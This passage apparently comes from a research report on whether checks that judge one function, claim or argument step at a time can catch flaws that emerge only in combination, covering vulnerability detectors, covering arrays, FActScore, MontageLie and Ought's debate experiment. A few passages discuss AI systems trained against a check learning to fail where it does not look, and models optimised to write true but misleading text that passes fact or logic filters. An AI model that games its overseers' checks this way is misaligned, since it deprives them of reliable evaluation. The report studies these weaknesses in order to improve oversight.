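The team then had GPT-4.1 summarise the security implications of each caller, callee and global variable and select the most relevant ones. Accuracy still fell when CodeBERT and UniXcoder received this selection, but it rose when the team trained a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to explain its reasoning as well as give a verdict. The full system reached 67.8% on PrimeVul, compared with 65.4% without the selection step and 52.5%, little better than guessing, without the training in reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model to reason about the code.

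The benefit also depended on the type of flaw. The full system scored 27 percentage points higher than UniXcoder on PrimeVul's access-control flaws, although that group had only 48 functions. A permission check is often in a different function from the action it protects, so context could plausibly help a lot. On another collection, TitanVul, the system did worse than UniXcoder at finding code that releases the same memory twice. Finding such an error requires working out the order of events along many possible paths through the program, and a list of callers and callees does not give that order.

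Another approach lets the model look for the context it needs. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, a model with 7 billion parameters learns to query a map of how the program's functions call one another and how data moves between them. The model first imitates investigations by a stronger model. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching a correct verdict, naming the right type of flaw, and citing the same pieces of code as the stronger model.

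The test uses pairs, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and a detector gets credit for a pair only if it judges both correctly. This prevents a detector from scoring well by calling everything vulnerable. If a detector flags each function at random with probability $q$, it gets a pair right with probability

$$q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The trained model got 37.8% of pairs right. Claude Opus 4.7, which saw only the function, got 27.3%, barely above the best that guessing can do. But an earlier agent called JitVul, which could also look up callers and callees, got only 5.1%, so the ability to look things up was not enough by itself.

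Rewarding the model for citing the right code helped more. The new model scored 28.9% when rewarded only for the verdict and the type of flaw, and the citation reward accounted for the rest of the gain. The final model also made fewer queries, an average of 4.3 per function, down from 7.6 after imitation alone. It seems to have learned which facts to look for, and a judge needs to know this whenever the relevant code is a small part of a large program.

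The *VULPO* study used a stricter test, in which a model had to identify the actual flaw in the vulnerable version and recognise that the repaired version did not have it. The models received the function, other functions up to two calls away, and the relevant definitions. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22.5% of pairs right, and a far smaller model that Li, Yu and colleagues had trained for the task got 22.6%. DeepSeek usually failed by overlooking the flaw. In 72% of pairs it reported the flaw in neither version, even though it had the surrounding code.

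The models in these tests are small or old, and newer ones are much better at finding bugs. But the more recent reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested often opened the right file and still missed the bug. To recognise this kind of flaw, a judge needs access to the context and must also notice which of the available facts matter.

People may have less trouble with divided work if they can still consult the rest of it. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review two changes to a small computer game. One change programmed the behaviour of one enemy, and the other moved code that all the enemies used into a single place. The researchers had hidden three defects in the changes. Half of the reviewers received both changes combined into one, and the other half received them separately.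 Everyone could open the rest of the project.

The reviewers of the combined change found 20 of a possible 42 defects, and those who received two separate changes found 17 of 42. The difference was not statistically significant, though with only 14 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Reviewers of the combined change raised six false alarms and reviewers of the separate changes raised one, a statistically significant difference. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the combined change complained that only one part of the program used a certain method, when other parts used it too. Reviewers of the separate changes also looked for context more often. Di Biase and colleagues did not test what happens when reviewers cannot see the rest of the program, so their result supports splitting up a review only when reviewers can see it.

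### Reporting conditions instead of verdicts

A local judge can also keep to one function but report the conditions under which it is unsafe. Risse and colleagues give the example of a function in TensorFlow Lite, a library for running neural networks on small devices, that divides by an argument called `num_splits`. The function's code shows that passing zero would crash the program, but not whether a caller can ever do so. The judge can report "unsafe if `num_splits` is zero", which keeps information that an answer of "pass" or "fail" would lose.

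Let $U$ be the set of circumstances in which the function would be unsafe, and let $R$ be the set of circumstances that can arise in the actual program. The function makes the program vulnerable exactly when

$$U \cap R \neq \varnothing.$$

The local judge describes $U$, and someone who knows the rest of the program checks whether anything in $U$ can happen. This more informative report makes it possible to combine the parts correctly, as in the two-bit example, where the judges could report the bit itself instead of a verdict. It also makes the integration check easier, because the checker knows which fact to look for.

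Risse and colleagues suggested this approach, and Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, built a version of it called Creed. Creed gives a language model one function and asks it to work through five steps:

1. Identify what the code does, both in detail and as a whole.
2. Infer what the developer must have assumed.
3. Judge whether each assumption is reasonable by normal security standards.
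4. Work out the conditions under which the assumption would fail.
5. Report the potential vulnerabilities that follow.

One of their examples is a sign-in function that follows the standard practice of returning the same error message whether the email address is unknown or the password is wrong. The developer presumably assumed that an attacker could not tell the two cases apart, and so could not find out who has an account. But the function scrambles the password for comparison only when the account exists, which takes time. Creed reported that the assumption fails if the two responses take noticeably different times, which was the actual vulnerability.

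Liu and Böhme tested Creed on 50 functions with recently disclosed flaws, written in ten programming languages. Creed correctly explained the known flaw in 39. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Creed uses, explained 34 when it could reason at length but had only a general instruction to look for vulnerabilities. The team also tested Creed on the repaired versions. In 33 of the 50 pairs, it reported the flaw in the vulnerable function and not in the repaired one.

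These results are compatible with the finding that all 151 functions needed context. A single function may be enough to suspect a flaw and describe what would trigger it, but not to establish that the trigger can occur. The flaws also differ in type. The functions that Risse and colleagues studied were mainly in C, and many had memory errors, whereas 40 of the 50 newer flaws concerned the meaning of the code. For example, one function let a user cancel a payment after checking only that the payment belonged to the same website as the user. Liu and Böhme regard such unreasonable assumptions as flaws in any context. But by the stricter standard, even this function would be safe if every caller had already checked that the payment was the user's own.

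The main drawback is the number of conditions that someone has to follow up. Creed produced 310 findings on the 50 functions, or about eight for each known flaw that it explained. But when Liu and Böhme examined the first finding for each function, they judged 37 of the 50 to be real vulnerabilities, including 14 that they had not been looking for. In 10 of the 13 false alarms, the condition was correct, but a caller or a protective callee already prevented it from arising. The local judge could not have dismissed those 10 findings, because that required seeing the other functions.

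Filtering the findings without losing real flaws is difficult. When Liu and Böhme passed Creed's findings to a group of AI agents that debate and discard weak reports, the number of findings per known flaw fell from 7.9 to 2.8, but the flaws explained also fell, from 39 to 18. Searching the program for the condition stated in each finding might work better, because it would test the finding against the relevant facts. Creed does not do this search and leaves a human auditor to check the surrounding code. At this test's rate of about six findings per function, a program with 10,000 functions would leave the auditor around 60,000 conditions to check.

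Some conditions depend on facts that are not in the program. In one flaw that Creed missed, a user without permission to download a file could still share it. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on the application's policy, so even a judge with access to every caller and callee would need the developers to explain what the permissions were meant to allow.

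## Software failures that need several conditions at once

Researchers studying security flaws usually check whether one function is enough to recognise a flaw, rather than counting how many pieces of code are needed. Software testers have made a similar count, of how many conditions must hold at once for a program to fail. A condition here means that an input or setting has a particular value or falls within a particular range. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. A tester who tried each condition without the other would have missed this failure.

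### How many conditions it takes

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, classified software failures by how many conditions it took to trigger them. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system, still in development, for collecting and storing scientific data. The reports described how staff had found and resolved each fault. The team compared the results with earlier counts from 15 years of US medical device recalls and from bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server.

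Bryce, Lei and colleagues (2010), in *Combinatorial Testing*, list the results alongside later figures for network security software. Each entry is the percentage of failures that needed at most the given number of conditions.

| Software | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
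| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Testing every value separately would therefore have missed 32% to 83% of these failures, depending on the system. Testing every pair of values would have missed 3% to 38%, and testing every triple 1% to 13%. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this pattern the interaction rule in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. NIST (2016) reported that no one had found a failure involving more than six conditions.

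The number of conditions needed to trigger a failure can differ from the number of pieces of code someone would have to read to detect it. On the USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that crashed the ship's network. This failure needed only one condition, and a test with a zero in that field would have exposed it. But as with the division in TensorFlow Lite, the code that divided might not have shown whether a zero could reach it. The table therefore shows how hard failures are to trigger, but a local judge may be unable to detect even a failure that is easy to trigger.

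### The failures that nobody explained

These counts include only failures that someone noticed and explained. Of the 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 came with enough information to count the conditions that caused the failure. In 106 of those (97%), the failure needed at most two conditions. If all the other failures needed more than two, the share needing at most two would be 31%.

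The unexplained failures are probably more complex on average. If every setting has ten equally likely values, a particular pair of values occurs in one run in 100, but a particular combination of six in one run in a million. Few people would see a failure that required all six, and fewer could reproduce it. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, found that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to involve more conditions.

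When a browser or server report left it unclear whether a condition was necessary, the researchers counted it, so some of those failures may need fewer conditions than the table suggests. In Kuhn and colleagues' data, failures of systems still in development were harder to trigger than failures of products already in use. They had expected the opposite, because testing should have removed the simple failures from products in use.

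Researchers can avoid the bias by testing every combination. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, did this for JHipster, a program that generates web applications from the user's choice of database, login system and other options. Using 80 machines for four nights, they built and tested 26,256 configurations, all the permitted ones except a few types they had excluded. Of these, 35.7% failed, and six faults accounted for 99.1% of the failures. Five of the faults required a combination of two options, and the sixth required four. For instance, every application that combined MongoDB with social network logins failed, because JHipster left out a necessary line of code.

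The developers had been routinely testing 12 popular configurations, and all 12 worked. The fault that required four options affected 5.6% of configurations, compared with 0.5% for the MongoDB fault, so a fault that requires more conditions is not always rarer. Users and developers had independently reported most of the six faults, so Halin and colleagues concluded that bug reports approximate the full list well. This is reassuring about the older counts, but the study covered only one program. Its tests also mainly detected applications that would not build or failed automatically generated tests, so an application that ran but gave wrong answers could have passed.

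### Covering arrays

Combinatorial testing is an integration check based on the interaction rule. A tester runs the whole program under a few combinations of settings, chosen so that every small group of values occurs in at least one test. The list of combinations is called a covering array. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines a covering array of strength $t$ as an array with one column per setting and one row per test, where for any $t$ columns, every possible combination of their values appears in at least one row.

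Ten on-off settings have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, but six tests cover every pair. In this array, 1 means on and 0 means off.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
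| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every setting is off in test 1. Each is on in three of the other five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two settings are both on in at least one test, because two groups of three tests out of five must overlap. Each is also on in some test where the other is off, because the two groups are different but equally large. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so six tests are just enough for ten settings.

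The array does not cover every triple. For example, A and B are never both on while C is off, so the tests would miss a failure that requires those three values. The six tests cover 660 of the 960 possible combinations of three values, or 69%, and covering all of them takes 12 tests. The minimum number of tests keeps rising as the combinations get larger, and for combinations of five or six values, mathematicians know only a range for it.

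| Size of group | Combinations of values to cover | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 6 |
| 3 | 960 | 12 |
| 4 | 3,360 | 24 |
| 5 | 8,064 | 48–56 |
| 6 | 13,440 | 96–116 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Testing every combination of values in every group of $t$ settings, where each setting has $v$ values, takes at least $v^t$ tests, because a single group has that many combinations. For a fixed group size, the minimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. Ten tests can cover every pair among 100 on-off settings, and 14 can do so for 1,000. When each setting has more values, the number of tests rises quickly with group size. Kuhn and colleagues report that 180 tests can cover every pair among 20 settings with ten values each, but estimate that covering every group of four may require about 20,000.

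In JHipster, 41 tests covered every pair of options and found five of the six faults. Covering every triple took 126 tests and found all six, including the fault that required four options, which one test triggered by chance. Randomly chosen configurations did almost as well, with 41 finding 4.5 faults on average and 126 finding 5.3. Much of the benefit therefore came from testing varied configurations, whether or not they covered every pair.

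### When only pairs are affordable

An overseer who can test every pair of settings, but no larger groups, should expect to miss some failures. Testing only pairs would have missed between 3% and 38% of the failures in each of the five sets above, and the overseer of a new kind of system would not know where in that range it falls. If the settings are simple, testing larger groups is probably worthwhile, since covering every group of four among ten on-off settings takes only 24 tests, compared with 6 for every pair.

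Judging the results may take more work than running the tests. Bryce and colleagues point out that someone has to determine the correct result for each test. A crash is obvious, but an online shop that charges the wrong price keeps running. If each test of an AI system produces a long report, the overseer must judge 24 long reports after 24 tests. A covering array reduces the number of wholes that someone must judge, but it doesn't make each one easier to judge, and that difficulty was the reason for dividing the work.

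The overseer could instead look for clashes by comparing the parts of a single piece of work, but this loses most of the reduction in checks. One test of ten settings covers 45 pairs, because a fault in any of them makes the program fail, while a judge who compares two passages covers only one pair. A report of 100 passages has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 groups of four. Even a judge who could reliably compare ten passages at a time would need at least 110 readings to cover every pair and 1,348 to cover every triple.

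*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) warns that more comparisons also mean more false alarms. If each of the 4,950 comparisons has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an overseer that rejects any report with one apparent inconsistency would reject a consistent report about 99% of the time.

### Where the analogy with software breaks down

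A covering array requires a list of settings and their possible values. JHipster's menu of options provides one, but an essay or a plan has no such list, and we have no reason to expect each of its problems to involve six parts or fewer. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a set of claims can be contradictory even when every pair of claims in it is compatible.

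They also describe a case in which every claim matters. Ten people sit in a circle, and ten statements each say whether two neighbours voted the same way or differently. Going once around the circle leads back to the first person's vote, so the number of "differently" statements must be even. If exactly one statement says "differently", the ten statements cannot all be true, but any nine of them can. A judge who sees nine statements at a time will therefore never find a contradiction. This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often such cases occur in real documents.

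Failures can also depend on order and timing. Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events, but the steps of a plan can conflict because of their order. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that in train-control software, tests of every pair found an average of 52% of the faults that researchers had inserted, tests of every triple found 57%, and tests of every group of four found 60%. Because larger groups helped so little, the tests were probably missing something else, such as the right timing or the right values of continuous inputs.

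AI models can fail on combinations of changes that look minor individually. Researchers already use covering arrays to test neural networks, but *TestifAI* (2026) notes that the method assumes most failures come from combinations of only a few conditions. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked models questions about photographs and altered the photograph, the wording of the question, or both. A small Qwen model correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred and when some characters in the question were wrong, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

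For each question, Wan and Wang tried 20 changes to the photograph, 20 to the wording, and all 400 combinations of the two. They took the questions that two Qwen models had answered correctly both in the original form and after each change made alone. The models got between 26% and 29% of these questions wrong under at least one combination, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. About 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers repeated the tests, so most were not random.

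The researchers also described each combination by four settings: the type and strength of each of the two changes. They then built covering arrays, which are sets of 25 tests that together include every pair of values from any two settings. For these models, the arrays found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions, while the 25 combinations that had most often caused other models to fail found about 80%.

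The older failure counts also describe programmers' accidental mistakes. A system trained against a check might learn to fail in cases the check does not cover. Leike and colleagues saw this risk in incomplete evaluations. If developers train a system until it passes the six tests above, nothing in that training discourages a failure when A and B are on and C is off.

The overseer can make this harder by drawing a new array each time, randomly reordering the columns and swapping on and off in some of them. Each new array would have a 69% chance of catching any given three-setting failure, and four would have a 99% chance. But if the system fails under only one of the 1,024 full combinations, six tests have a 0.6% chance of including it.

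## True sentences that add up to a false account

An essay has no menu of settings from which to build a covering array, so people who check long AI answers for accuracy usually divide them into claims. The best-known method is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each give one piece of information. Another model, or a person, then checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, define the score of a text as

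$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{number of facts that the source supports}}{\text{number of facts in the text}}.$$

A biography with 30 facts scores 90% if Wikipedia supports 27 of them. According to *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. But each check is simple, and the results show which facts are wrong.

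Chiang and Lee point out that the method assumes that true claims always combine into a true account. In this report's terms, it treats accuracy as composable. Suppose a hospital's records support this account: "Maria developed a high fever. Dr Osei gave her an antibiotic. The hospital moved her to intensive care." An AI system instead writes: "Dr Osei gave Maria an antibiotic. She developed a high fever. The hospital moved her to intensive care." A reader of the second version would probably conclude that the antibiotic made Maria ill.

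Both versions contain the same three claims, and the records support all of them, so both score 100%. Accuracy is therefore an emergent property when judges see one claim at a time. A search for contradictions can expose mistakes in a long story, but it would find nothing here because the sentences don't contradict one another.

The way a text joins its claims can cause the same problem. If the AI system writes that Maria developed a fever because Dr Osei gave her an antibiotic, a splitter might produce two true facts and drop the "because". Keeping the link as a third claim, that the antibiotic caused the fever, would let a checker reject it. The reordered version is harder to catch because no word in it states the false link.

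### Lies made by reordering events

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie to test how well automatic evaluators detect this kind of reordering. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

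They started with 1,303 accurate summaries of television episodes and literary texts, and made misleading versions of each in three steps:

1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, broke the summary into separate events in chronological order.
2. An algorithm shuffled the events.
3. GPT-4o mini wrote a new text one event at a time, presenting each event as happening after those already told.

Each summary has four misleading versions, which differ in how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. The easiest version to detect reverses 80–90% of the pairs, and the hardest reverses 5–15%. For ten events, which form 45 pairs, that means 36 to 40 reversed pairs in the easiest version and 3 to 6 in the hardest. Two people checked 200 of the misleading versions and found that, at each level of difficulty, at least 96% changed the meaning of the original and at least 98% kept the events intact.

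An evaluator scores how well a summary agrees with the original episode or literary text. The table shows the chance that an accurate summary scores higher than a misleading one, averaged over the four levels, so guessing would get 50%. The last row is DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own evaluator, which checks the order of events as well as individual facts.

| Evaluator | Unit of judgement | Result |
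|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | Single facts | 50.5% |
| SummaC-Conv | Single sentences | 55.9% |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole summary | 58.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole summary | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole summary | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | Single facts and their order | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing. A stronger model would not change this, because the accurate and misleading texts contain the same facts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the sentence-based evaluators did slightly better because their units are larger. But ROUGE-1, which only counts the words two texts share, also scored 54%, so small differences in wording may explain part of that advantage.

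The models that judged whole summaries could see the order of events but still often missed the problem. GPT-4o mini's result fell from 68.8% on the easiest versions to 58.6% on the hardest. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and several are small, so current models would probably do much better. The tested models were limited by their ability, whereas FActScore is limited because splitting a summary discards information.

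DoveScore separates events from descriptions such as "octopuses have three hearts", whose position in the text doesn't matter. It checks each fact against the source, then lists the correct events twice, once in the source's order and once in the summary's. Let $S_E$ be the share of events that the source supports, $S_D$ the share of descriptions it supports, and $\alpha$ the share of all facts that are events. Let $S_O$ be the share of pairs of correct events that are in the right order. Then

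$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D.$$

All three facts in the false account of Maria's illness are events, and all are correct, but one of the three pairs is reversed. Its DoveScore would therefore be 67%, while its FActScore would be 100%.

With the same underlying model, checking order improved the result on MontageLie by almost 15 percentage points. However, DoveScore was only one point better than asking GPT-4o mini to judge the whole summary, and slightly worse on the hardest versions. Judging from the formula, one reason may be that small reorderings are easily lost among ordinary errors. If a summary has ten events and 3 of the 45 pairs are reversed, a perfect check of order lowers the score by about 7%, while one wrong verdict on an event lowers it by 10%.

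The formula also weights every reversed pair equally, even though reversing the fever and the antibiotic changes who seems to be at fault and reversing two unrelated errands changes nothing important. An overseer would learn more from a list of the reversed pairs than from their share. The list would have to be based on the order of events that the text implies, since a truthful account can begin with the ending and then go back.

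### Biographies that merge several people

Chiang and Lee found a similar failure when two people share a name. They asked Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the first belongs to a swimmer and the second to a man known for American football. The biography scored 100% on FActScore, although it describes someone who never existed.

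To study how often this happens, they collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. For each name, a program retrieved five Wikipedia passages, and a model used them to write a biography with citations. The passages had titles such as "Dick Hanley (swimmer)", so the models often had enough information to tell the people apart.

Chiang and Lee also devised a corrected score, D-FActScore. It first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. For each group, it finds the Wikipedia page that fits best and counts a fact as correct only if that page supports it. A text that openly describes two Dick Hanleys has two groups, so its score does not drop. Annotators calculated both scores for 100 biographies from each of three models, and an automatic version did the same using GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT.

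| Model | FActScore, by people | D-FActScore, by people | Gap, by people | Gap, automatic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 points | 8.9 points |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 points | 7.3 points |

The correction reverses the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama tended to copy sentences from the retrieved passages, which kept its individual facts accurate, while Tulu copied less but was better at distinguishing between people. Someone who chose between them by FActScore would have picked the model with the less accurate biographies.

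Merging is less common in ordinary use than these gaps suggest, because Chiang and Lee chose ambiguous names on purpose and the models are old. But the gaps show how much a claim-by-claim score can miss. Citations wouldn't necessarily expose the problem either, because each one can lead to a page that supports its sentence. The reader would have to notice that the pages are about different people.

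When a biography merges different people, the error lies in how its facts combine. Replacing either of Dick Hanley's dates, for example, would make his biography consistent. D-FActScore assigns the error to individual facts by convention, taking the best-fitting person as the subject and counting any fact about someone else as an error. The automatic version almost always found the right number of apparent people but measured smaller gaps than the annotators did, so it probably lost accuracy when choosing the page or checking the facts.

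Another solution is to rewrite each claim so that it identifies its subject. A biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson might wrongly credit her with a medal from the 1986 European Athletics Championships, and the claim could pass because another athlete called Ann Jansson won one. If the claim specifies "the Swedish footballer", a judge who sees only that claim can reject it. The added description works as a certificate, because if every claim is true and identifies the same person, the biography cannot have merged two people. But whoever adds the description has to read the rest of the text to know whom the claim is about.

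In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) tried three ways of adding such context to 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. A small checking model judged 68.7% of the original claims correctly and between 73.4% and 76.2% of the rewritten ones. It still misjudged most of the claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, though its accuracy on them rose from 22.4% to at most 38.8%.

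Adding too much context creates a different problem. In one of Gunjal and Durrett's examples, "the album was released in 2018" becomes a claim about a compilation album released in 2018. If a source confirms the date but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, it no longer supports the whole claim, so a checker may reject a correct date. Gunjal and Durrett estimate that, in a separate set of ChatGPT answers, two of the methods added too much context to 1.7% and 9.6% of claims.

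### Does splitting improve accuracy?

Splitting a claim into parts does not reliably improve the verdict, even when the claim has no hidden problem of order or identity. Tang, Laban and Durrett compared judging a sentence as a whole with splitting it into atomic facts and accepting it only if every fact passed. Splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and roughly doubled the cost. The effect on seven smaller, specialised checkers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2.

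*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) found that splitting has inconsistent effects because it makes each judgement easier but also introduces noise, such as omitted context or changed meaning. The best size for a claim also depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checkers such as a 7-billion-parameter Llama model did not perform best on claims as small as FActScore's.

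Splitting can now be fairly accurate. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a system for checking long veterinary answers, examined 120 passages and found faults in how the system had split 11 of them, such as a slight change of meaning or an unresolved pronoun. Correcting the faults barely changed the scores. Better splitting would still not help with the reordered account of Maria's illness, because a splitter can divide that account perfectly.

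Finding the right evidence for each part may be a bigger obstacle. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-14B use news articles to judge rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news. The table gives the model's scores, which reflect both missed errors and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

| What the model received | Score |
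|---|---|
| The whole claim and the articles | 0.56 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, and the articles repeated for each part | 0.59 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, and passages that people had chosen for each part | 0.63 |
| Parts with another model run's verdicts, and the articles repeated for each part | 0.43 |

Splitting clearly helped only when people had supplied both the verdicts and the matching passages. It made the result much worse in the last row, which is closest to how an automatic system would work. Even with a correct verdict on every part, the model often misjudged the whole claim. This does not necessarily mean that it combined the verdicts badly, because different annotators had labelled the wholes and the parts.

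*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes a system that splits text into small units while trying to preserve their context. Given the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", an ordinary splitter may produce "France has a population of 64.5 million", which loses both conditions. TriQua keeps this as the core fact and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers. It judges the fact with its qualifiers but scores each of the three components separately, so a wrong year makes one component wrong instead of the whole claim. Qualifiers can also record a cause or a place in a sequence.

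TriQua's scores for 157 biographies were closer to human scores than two rival systems' scores were. But each human score was the share of a biography's atomic facts that annotators found to be supported. A biography that merged two people could get a high score from the annotators too, so the comparison can't show whether qualifiers help detect false accounts made of true statements.

When Liu and colleagues tested short claims with the evidence already provided, checking each claim whole worked best. The largest model scored 86.2% this way, compared with 85.9% using TriQua and 81–84% using the rival systems. With a smaller model, the advantage over TriQua grew to about four points. One reason is that TriQua rejects a claim if any part fails. If a claim has three true parts and the checker independently accepts each with 95% probability, it accepts the whole claim only 86% of the time.

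These results mainly concern claims of a sentence or two, which a strong model can easily judge whole. Splitting may still be worthwhile for long texts, because an overseer can then see where an error is and give a search engine a specific query. The evidence does not support assuming that it also makes the overall verdict more accurate.

### True accounts that still mislead

A reliable check of order and reference would catch the reordered account of Maria's illness and the merged biographies. It would not catch every false connection. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and neither is about the wrong place, but the "because" is false. They did not evaluate errors of this kind. A system that records causes, as TriQua can, could test the link here because the sentence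 states it openly. (False links matter even more in arguments, where each step is supposed to follow from earlier ones.)

Omissions are harder to detect. Suppose an account says only that Dr Osei gave Maria an antibiotic and that the hospital then moved her to intensive care. The people and the order are right, but without the earlier fever the antibiotic again looks responsible. FActScore, D-FActScore and TriQua measure only whether the facts in a text are correct. Other methods also estimate how many of the expected facts a text includes, but as Liu and colleagues note, someone has to choose how many facts to expect or list them. A count also wouldn't show that the fever matters more than, say, Maria's room number.

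A text can also mislead through what its wording implies. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers will assume that the fight came first and probably led to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is literally true but misleading. A check of the order of events could catch this if it treated "and" as "and then".

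In their main example, a true statement misleads without any reordering of events. Suppose the only known fact is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. It follows that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will rise by 10%, since "A or B" is true whenever A is. But people who read this will think that other countries may face the increase, though nothing supports that. A checker that tests only whether a statement follows from known facts will approve this one, even if the checker sees the whole text and makes no mistake.

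Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) accept this as a real limit on logical checks in *SoK*, their survey of 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking. They add that splitting a claim may preserve its truth but lose what it implies, and they found no established criterion for when splitting preserves even truth. The limit matters less for arithmetic. VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with company filings, accepted none of 600 false claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

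Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called claim expansion. A language model lists the conclusions that readers would probably draw from a statement, a logical checker tests each one, and the statement's score is the share that passes. This turns an implication into an explicit claim that a local judge can reject. They have not tested it, and the model might miss an important inference or include ones that nobody would draw. The score also has the same weakness as DoveScore's, because one damaging implication among twenty harmless ones would lower it by only about 5%.

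Chan and colleagues also expect that a language model optimised to get past logical filters could learn to write statements that are formally sound but misleading. A model trained only to raise its FActScore could mislead in a similar way, because the score stays the same when the model puts true claims in a misleading order or omits the fact that explains them.

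## Arguments judged one step at a time

In an argument, unlike a list of facts, the claims are meant to support one another, so a judge can check each link as well as each claim. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested whether people can tell true claims from false ones when each person sees only one step of the argument. This is a variant of debate, a proposed method of oversight in which AI systems argue against each other and a person, who usually sees the whole exchange, picks the winner.

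### How the experiment worked

An Ought employee read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Some claims were true and others false, and the employee had to be at least 90% sure which. The employee then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, as a tree with the claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. Another person who had read the whole review chose quotations to rebut the steps, for instance by showing that a supporting quotation was taken out of context.

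The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. Neither the quotations nor the rebuttals could exceed 200 characters.

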